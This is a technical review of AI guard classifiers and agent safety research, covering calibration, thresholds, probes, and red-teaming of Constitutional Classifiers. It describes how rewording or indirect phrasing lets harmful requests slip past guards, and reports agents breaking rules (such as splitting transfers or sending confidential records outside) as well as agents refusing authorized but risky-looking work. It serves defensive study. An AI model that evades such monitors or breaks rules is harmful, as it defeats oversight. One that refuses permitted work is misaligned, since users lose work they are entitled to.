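Guard models' confidence scores aren't very accurate. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models' confidence with how often their verdicts were right. For Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest open-weight guards, the average gap was about 14 percentage points.

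Developers therefore usually run the classifier on a collection of harmless text and pick the threshold that blocks an acceptable share of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose thresholds that blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic, so the refusal rate on one set of conversations is only a rough guide to the rate on another.

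Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate also requires many prompts. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 10,000 WildChat prompts to set thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate, so each threshold depended on the 100 highest-scoring prompts. At a rate of 0.05%, each would have depended on only five.

Karne also found that lowering a guard's threshold made it miss fewer harmful requests but flag more harmless ones. One test used 344 harmful requests that a model had refused in blunt wording but answered in milder wording. OpenAI's open-weight guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them at a false-positive rate of 1% and 116 at 1.8%. The lower threshold would cause 8,000 more false refusals per million harmless prompts.

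### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones. The number of false alarms depends on how often it blocks the other 999,900.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |

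Even at the lower rate, five of every six blocks are mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that a blocked exchange is harmful = (harmful exchanges / harmless exchanges) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the odds that a block is correct are 100/999,900 × 0.95/0.0005, or about 0.19 to 1. Halving the false-positive rate would double these odds, while perfect detection would add only five correct blocks and barely change them. If only 10 of the million exchanges were harmful, about 2% of the blocks would be correct.

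The harm from false alarms depends on how the service responds to an alarm. A harmless user who gets a refusal can usually rephrase or go elsewhere. If the service suspends accounts instead, the same error rate does much more harm. If employees review every alarm, they have to read about six cases to find a real one at the lower rate and 41 at the higher rate.

The rate of 100 in a million is an assumption, but the other figures come from real systems. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 0.05% figure is the refusal rate of their successor.

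### Inputs, outputs and whole exchanges

An input classifier can stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer, but it can't account for whether the model would have refused anyway or how detailed the answer would have been.

An output classifier scores the reply, which is closer to the harm, but the meaning of a reply may depend on the conversation. If the office agent writes that it has sent the file to the address the employee gave, only the earlier messages show whether the file was the customer list and whether the address belonged to an outsider. An exchange classifier therefore scores the reply together with the preceding conversation. It can do so repeatedly while the model is writing, so the software can stop a reply partway through.

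A harmful request can also mislead a classifier into judging a harmless reply unsafe. When Lek and colleagues tested this, the prompt changed the verdict on the reply in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models. Guards with separate instructions for judging prompts and replies largely avoided the problem.

A fourth kind of classifier, the activation probe, computes a score from activations that the protected model already computes, rather than processing the text itself. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token in the same pass that generates it, so they can flag a reply before it is complete. A probe still has to learn the boundary between allowed and disallowed use, which the paper describes as highly nuanced for security work.

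Google uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but performing well under other changes, such as conversations with several turns, also required more varied training data. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

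### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's original system used separate input and output classifiers. In further testing, attackers got past it with exchanges that looked harmless when a classifier had only part of the context. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5. The new classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run.

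To reduce the cost, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A cheap first stage scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the first version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of running the second stage on one exchange as 1, the average cost per exchange was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

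As in Claude Code's auto mode, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, and can release it. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging. This does little harm to users, because the first stage can't refuse anything by itself.

Most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. The probe joins the activations from every layer at token *t* into one long list *a*ₜ and computes

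*z*ₜ = *u* · *a*ₜ + *b*, P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

where training sets the weights *u* and the constant *b*. With activations already available, this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe must score a reply that isn't finished. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the scores toward 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged *z*ₜ over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. They then weighted the training loss at each token by

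*q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₖ)

where *z̄*ₜ is the average and the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. A token with an average of 3 gets 148 times the weight of one with an average of −2. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore counts for little, while a stretch of high scores in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The average of their scores did better than either alone, and the two scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same data they used to measure its performance, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly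 as well.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's *z* plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls to roughly an eighth, from 0.43 to about 0.055. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

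| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

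Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's published rate of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop didn't come from the new design. The like-for-like reduction is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and counts every refused query, harmful or not, so the false-positive rate is at most slightly above 0.05%.

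Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours searching the final system for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one, and the only serious weakness they did find took 30 hours to discover.

This is good evidence that breaking the system takes considerable work, but weaker evidence that the system beats its predecessors. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding one is unremarkable. The original design's rate would have produced 3.7. With a single success, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the rate measured for the original design. The tests also differed in their protected models, questions and rewards.

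The result also doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Participants in the testing program didn't find one for the earlier cascade either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An attacker who needs only one answer also has an easier task than the testers did. The questions covered weapons capable of mass casualties, so the result doesn't apply to a classifier meant to stop an employee from emailing a customer file. Nobody knows how many harmful exchanges were in the production traffic, so the refusal rate doesn't indicate how many got through.

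### Equivalent texts with different scores

The testers at Anthropic were trying to defeat the classifiers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether ordinary paraphrasing changes a guard model's verdict. In their main example, a guard gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and the reply "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Scores above 0.5 count as safe, so the guard classed the second refusal as unsafe. The second reply implies that the request was improper, but neither reply contains anything harmful.

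To measure this systematically, they had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and then remove the paraphrases that changed the meaning. They ran the originals and the remaining paraphrases through six open-weight guards: a larger and a smaller version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They counted a label flip if at least one paraphrase was classified differently from the original.

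Among texts that a guard first scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), between 36% and 75% had a flip, depending on the guard. Among those first scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above), fewer than 1% did. Among those scored in between, 24% to 83% did. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous, because a text that the guard would have blocked gets through after rewording, though some of these flips may correct an original error.

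These rates don't measure the chance that a single rewording will flip a verdict. If each of a text's ten paraphrases independently has a 7% chance of flipping the verdict, at least one will flip it 52% of the time. The groups of confidently unsafe texts also seem to have been small. For example, the rate for the smaller Granite Guardian was 35.71%, which is what 5 flips in 14 texts would give.

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning. When the researchers checked the filtering model against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted at its basic setting were close in meaning. Requiring a confidence of at least 98% raised that to 92%, but the model then found only 7% of the true paraphrases. In one pair from the appendix, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction. The guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90,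 and the change in meaning seems to justify at least part of that rise.

A set of hand-written refusals avoids this problem. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of them an average safety score of at least 0.96. But for 12 of the 19 paraphrases, the score differed from the reference refusal's by more than 0.9 in at least one conversation. A gap like the one between 0.98 and 0.41 is therefore unusual, but it occurs with more than one wording.

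In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that judge an agent's actions and found much less sensitivity to ordinary rewording. Rewording the user's request in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial spacing change did. Translating the request had a larger effect on small and purpose-built guards.

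### Training guards to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give paraphrases the same score. For each set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they chose a target *p̂* and minimized

(1/*n*) × (|*p*₁ − *p̂*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *p̂*|)

The method needs no human labels, but a guard can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by calling everything safe. The choice of target therefore matters. When the researchers used the mean as the target, scores drifted upward, and some guards no longer rated any text as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, also fell.

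The method sets a target score for a set of paraphrases based on how their safety scores are spread. It converts the scores to log-odds and compares the quartiles. If a minority of paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a minority score much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. For example, five paraphrases with safety scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.30, but the method sets the target at 0.06 so that the two paraphrases that look safer don't raise the scores of the others.

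Flip rates, averaged over the three confidence groups, fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points (the paper's figure of about 2.5% is the relative increase). ShieldGemma became more consistent but not much more useful, because its accuracy was still only 49% on a two-way decision.

Training also moves texts from one confidence group to another, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. In a separate experiment in the same paper, temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3% purely by changing which texts were in that group. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by a constant, so it can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

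Pinneri and Louizos say that the improvement generalizes to styles absent from the guards' training data. They tested this with paraphrases in Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The table shows the share of texts with at least one flip before and after training.

| Guard | First scored unsafe | Ambiguous | First scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
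| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The claim holds for texts first scored unsafe, where all six rates fell. But 4 of the 18 rates rose. In three of those cases, training made a guard more likely to change a confident "safe" to "unsafe" when a text was rewritten in an unusual style. This happened with both versions of Llama Guard and the larger Granite Guardian. Their rates were also far above the 1% ceiling for ordinary paraphrases, both before and after training. A guard that scores ordinary paraphrases consistently may still score a text as unsafe because its style is unfamiliar.

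### Public and newly written prompts

A guard may also do well on a published test because its developer trained it on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open-weight guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 unpublished prompts. Every guard was less accurate on the unpublished prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points.

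| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The two sets aren't directly comparable. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while all but 10 of the new ones were harmful, so a guard that rarely blocks anything would show a gap even if it caught old and new harmful prompts at the same rate. This seems to explain the whole gap for Llama Guard 3 8B. Calculated from Young's totals, its catch rate was 21% to 22% on the public harmful prompts and 19% to 27% on the new ones. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives about 90% and 29% to 36%, so its drop is real.

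The cause of that drop is less certain. Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also less openly harmful than the public ones. They tended to place the harmful request in a plausible setting, and Young expected them to be hard to detect when writing them. Because there were only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's gap but larger than Granite Guardian's.

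Young also varied the classification instructions given to five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% across seven versions, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator can therefore change a guard's performance by changing only its instructions. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five and had the largest gap on new prompts, although Young proposes such stability as a sign that a guard will generalize.

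Two guards, both built on general-purpose language models, sometimes answered the request instead of giving a verdict. This happened in 13.6% of responses for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. The software that reads the verdict can limit the damage by blocking anything that isn't a clear "safe".

### Blunt wording as a shortcut

A guard that has learned to recognize harmful requests by their wording will miss those that don't sound harmful. Karne tested this on 647 harmful requests, each prepared in three versions that stated the same aim indirectly, plainly or bluntly. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this. The table shows the share of requests each monitor flagged, with every threshold set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts.

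| Monitor | Indirect | Plain | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |

The probes were no steadier than the text guards. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output, but these results suggest that activations also vary with tone. Anthropic's probes may do better, since Karne's were trained on only 3,000 public prompts. Even with the threshold adjusted to allow a 10% false-positive rate, which few services would accept, the text guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests that the protected model answered only when they were worded more mildly.

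Karne then computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests, a direction much like the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed. Adding it to the activations for a set of indirect harmful requests, without changing the text, raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A direction computed from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Bluntness alone can evidently change whether Qwen3Guard flags a request, but Karne tried the intervention only on this guard.

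Retraining helped, but the results depended heavily on the choice of examples. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of examples, each time resetting the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. The first column below covers indirect harmful requests that the protected model would answer.

| Added training examples | Harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
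|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only the harmful training examples used indirect wording, the guard learned to associate that wording with harm. Adding harmless examples in the same style removed most of that effect. Alarming words caused a similar problem, as they did in Kim and Kim's experiments on refusal training, and the remedy was again to include them in both harmful and harmless examples. A common alternative is to add harmless prompts from a benchmark of false refusals. When these were added to harmful requests in their original wording,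 the share of harmful requests caught fell to 4%, because the harmless prompts were indirect and the guard learned to associate that style with safety.

Lek and colleagues trace such shortcuts to the training objective. A guard trained only to predict a verdict can rely on any feature that separates the two labels in its training data and ignore the rest of the text. On a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, WildGuard allowed 77% and Qwen3Guard 8B allowed 80%.

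Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, asks which label better explains the text:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The guard hides some of the words, estimates how probable they are under each label and repeats this with other words hidden. A positive score means that the text's estimated probability is higher under "unsafe". If the probabilities were exact, no other test could detect more harmful text at the same false-positive rate, but the guard only estimates them.

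LLaDA-Guard passed 88% of the harmless prompts that look unsafe, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 9 points, compared with 14 for Qwen3Guard. Its overall classification score was 84.9, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8, so its main gains are fewer false refusals and better calibration. Llama Guard 3 passed more of the harmless prompts, 95%, but did worse on the benchmarks that also contain harmful text.

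### One guard for many kinds of harm

A single guard often has to enforce very different rules. For example, an agent that deletes someone's emails without permission breaks a rule, but a guard that checks only for hateful or violent language would not flag it. Mo and colleagues argue that such rules interfere with one another when one model learns them all. They built RouteGuard, in which a first model chooses which of five specialist guards should examine a conversation. The specialist guards cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech.

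The systems were scored on identifying the category of harm, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, which combines the share of flagged categories that are right with the share of true categories found. The smallest specialist for agent safety scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general guard of the same size. But interference was not universal. For social risks, the largest general guard scored 74.2, compared with 71.8 for the specialist of the same size. Over all 15 categories, the largest version of RouteGuard scored 71.0, and the best single guard trained on the same data scored 70.5.

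The difference was larger on conversations from two datasets excluded from training, where RouteGuard scored 30.4 and the same single guard scored 19.2. Specialists reduced the drop on unfamiliar sources, but the score still fell by more than half.

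## When the output is an action

Refusal training and most guard classifiers learn mainly from conversations, where the harm is usually in the text itself. A tool call can do harm even if nothing in its text looks harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice the user asked it to reconcile. The payment goes to the right vendor for the right amount, but the user authorized only a review.

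Harm can also come from a sequence of steps. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank for *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The bank's policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a payment. When a prompt called for $2,000, an agent made two transfers of $1,000. Each was within the limit, but together they broke the rule against splitting.

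Finally, an agent keeps reading after the input classifier has run. The classifier scores the employee's message before the agent opens the customer file, so the score can't reflect the file's contents. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBoundary* that an agent may learn only during the task which resource it is handling and what authorization applies.

### Six ways of asking in Korean

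Kim tested whether the wording of Korean requests changes what agents do as well as what they write. Kim adapted 52 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and paired each with a harmless task on the same topic. Each request had a neutral form and five variants, each with a fixed phrase expressing politeness, indirectness, a superior's authority, urgency or a promise to take responsibility, for a total of 624 prompts.

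Three Qwen 3 models answered every prompt three times with tools and three times without. With tools, they could make up to four calls in a simulated environment, and code checked whether the calls broke predefined rules, for example by opening a restricted file without approval. The table shows how often the models broke these rules on the harmful tasks.

| Request form | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 32B |
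|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgency | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Taking responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

Urgency produced the most violations in all three models. Without tools, Kim detected no unsafe replies in any form. However, the test without tools searched replies for phrases of compliance or refusal, while the test with tools checked actions against rules, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

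On harmful tasks, the description of the environment also gave the models a label naming the request form, which is information a real agent would lack. The label may have caused some of the differences. Each form used one fixed template, and the urgent one changed more than the tone because it told the agent to skip a safeguard by leaving procedural checks until later.

Kim therefore ran another experiment comparing an urgent phrase that told the agent to follow the procedures with a calm phrase of similar length. Violations were still more common with the urgent phrase, at 7.7% against 2.6% for the 8B model, 5.1% against 1.9% for the 14B and 8.3% against 6.4% for the 32B. None of these differences was statistically significant. For the two smaller models, only three of the 52 tasks had different violation rates under the two phrases, and with three tasks the statistical test Kim used can't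 give a p-value below 0.25. The calm phrase also asked the agent to review the request and check the procedures, which may have made the agent more careful than a neutral phrase would have.

Inactivity is another possible explanation for the smaller models' results. The 8B model may have lacked violations with neutral wording because it rarely did anything. It completed only 11.5% of harmless tasks with that wording, compared with 64.1% with urgent wording. A change in activity can't explain the 32B model's results, because urgency tripled its violations while cutting its completion of harmless tasks from 55.1% to 29.5%.

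The wording also affected which model looked best. The 32B model completed the largest share of harmless tasks with neutral wording, but the 8B model did best on average across the six forms, at 58.8% compared with 50.3%.

### Which part of a request matters

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied which part of a harmful request most affects whether an agent calls its only tool, which fetched a web page whose address was in the request. They divided requests for 147 harmful behaviors into a domain (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a specificity (such as asking for steps). GPT-4o then wrote seven variants of each request by replacing the domain or the operation with neutral words, omitting the specificity, or combining these changes.

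With three parts that are each either original or neutral, there are four combinations of the other two parts for each part under study. The effect of the operation is

average over the four combinations of (call rate with neutral operation − call rate with original operation)

Averaged over seven open-weight models, the operation had an effect of 19 percentage points, the domain 8 and specificity 7. The operation also mattered most in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, where its effect ranged from 22.8 to 51.0 points. The open-weight models varied even more. The last two columns of the table come from a larger set of 296 behaviors.

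| Model | Effect of operation (points) | Harmful requests followed by a call | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −6.1 | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.6 | 89.9% | 78.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 10.9 | 84.5% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6 | 69.6% | 55.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 64.2% | 32.8% |

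Replacing the operation changes the task, so these effects aren't evidence of a harmful dependence on framing. An agent should be more willing to fetch a page when nobody is asking it to explain how to make a drug. The models that reacted more to the operation also tended to give fewer harmful answers, although seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

Nawal and colleagues are cautious about the cause because their variants changed not only a request's meaning but also its vocabulary, how easily someone could act on it and sometimes how natural it sounded. The 19 points therefore measure the effect of replacing that phrase, which may differ from the effect of the harmful operation itself. They suggest using pairs of requests with minimal differences to separate these explanations.

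Counting only tool calls would also have made Mistral 7B look very safe. It rarely fetched the page, but it gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests, nearly always without using the tool. Conversely, 33.6% of the calls that the seven models made on harmful requests came with a written refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira had also found this mismatch.

The same study includes a small test of whether refusal training carries over to tool use. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary replies, with no tool calls in the data. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. These three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The training damaged tool use in the other four models. Granite and Mistral 7B, for example, stopped calling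 the tool even for harmless requests. The results show that text refusals can carry over to actions, but with one training run per model, they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### The same prompt with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on prompts about bank transfers. Each model was tested with no tools, with a transfer tool that allowed violations, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. Each model received 50 prompts of each of five types in all three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table shows how often the models with tools attempted or completed a prohibited transfer.

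| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama complied perfectly, but Mistral gave advice that violated the policy in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency prompts and 2% of the authority prompts, according to the paper's results. Its abstract, however, reports perfect compliance for both models. Mistral's violation rate in emergencies was the same with and without tools, so Llama's results are stronger evidence that stating a rule correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it when it can act.

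Llama's violation rate was lowest for emergencies, whereas urgency produced the highest rates in Kim's study. The five types also differed in the task requested, not just the wording, so the table does not separate the effect of framing from that of the task.

Yu and colleagues argue that blocking hides many unsafe attempts, because Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%. The second figure is exactly half the first, as we would expect if Llama behaved similarly with both tools and the researchers divided the completed violations by all 100 runs, including the 50 in which the tool blocked violations. The gap may therefore reflect the design of the experiment and not a difference in behavior.

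### Text that arrives during the task

A web page can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains no planted instructions. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) matched 320 harmful behaviors with 1,405 real pages and tested eight open-weight models. The models received each harmful request either alone or with a relevant page. Either the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, or the model fetched it, in response to the harmful request or to an earlier harmless one. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

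When the model fetched a page for the harmful request, 47.1% of replies were rated 3 or higher, compared with 28.7% without a page. The average score rose from 1.80 to 2.66. Pasting the page into the context gave an average of 2.47, so most of the increase came from the text and a smaller part from using the tool. When the model made the fetch earlier, for a harmless request, the average was 2.44. The researchers suggest that acting on a harmful request makes a model less likely to refuse it.

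Even pages that warned against the behavior raised the average to 2.25. Those pages often didn't contain the harmful details in the replies, which suggests that the topic led the model to use information from its training. Irrelevant pages gave an average of 1.72, so fetching a page doesn't by itself explain the increase. The effect was much smaller in some closed models. Warning pages raised the average by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

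Checking the pages on arrival helped little. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly supported the harmful behavior. When it was given the harmful request along with the page, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the request was instead a neutral one to summarize the same pages, the rate fell to 35.0%. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the guard relies more on the request than on the page. Some of that drop is appropriate because summarizing a page is a different task, but an agent that fetches a page to summarize it still has the text in context when the next request arrives.

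### Looking risky and being forbidden

Some current agents are very good at avoiding forbidden actions but refuse much of the work they are allowed to do. Yang, Mi and colleagues built 1,000 families of four tasks that share tools and a workflow. Each family has an ordinary task, an openly harmful one, one that looks routine but requires an unauthorized action, and one that looks risky but is authorized. A language model simulated the tools, and judging models scored each agent's actions and their results.

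| Agent | Routine-looking but unauthorized: safe | Risky-looking but authorized: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, uncensored version | 66.4% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.5's overall score implies that it handled the other three types of task correctly about 78% of the time on average, so lack of skill probably isn't the main reason for its 28.7% on the fourth. Safety training does seem to affect actions, because the uncensored Qwen model completed far more of the authorized tasks than the other version and was safe on far fewer of the unauthorized ones. Most agents seem to base their caution on how a task looks as well as on what is permitted.

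Yang and colleagues also trained a separate module that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far. Across ten configurations, completion of risky-looking authorized tasks rose by an average of 18.2 points and safety on unauthorized tasks by 5.4. Because both improved, the module seems to have done more than make the agents more or less cautious overall. The module is still a learned defense, and the scores depend on judging models. Human and automatic helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons, but on a four-point scale a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

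### Chat classifiers on action records

An action record contains the user's request, the agent's tool calls and what the tools returned. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 on 400 such records from GPT-4.1. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, but a judging model found that in 20% of cases the agent had taken a risky action, such as sending confidential records to an outside service to save time.

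Llama Guard 4 flagged six records (1.5% of the total), and only one of those flags (0.25% of the total) was correct. It flagged about 1.3% of the risky records and about 1.6% of the others, so it did no better than flagging records at random.

When asked directly, GPT-4.1 called the risky action ethical in 3.25% of cases and rated it above a harmless alternative in 13.5%. When it had to do the work itself, it took a risky action in 20%. A developer who tests only a model's judgments about actions could therefore underestimate how often it will take risky ones.

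Chat guards do better when they have suspicious text to detect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, while blocking 10% of harmless cases. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with a similar rate of false blocks.

To isolate the problem, Jiao and Anderson tested three guard models on pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final call. The only difference was that one record's description of the called tool left out some information, and this omission made the call unsafe. The models ranked the unsafe record as riskier no more often than chance. When the records differed in openly harmful content, the models ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time.

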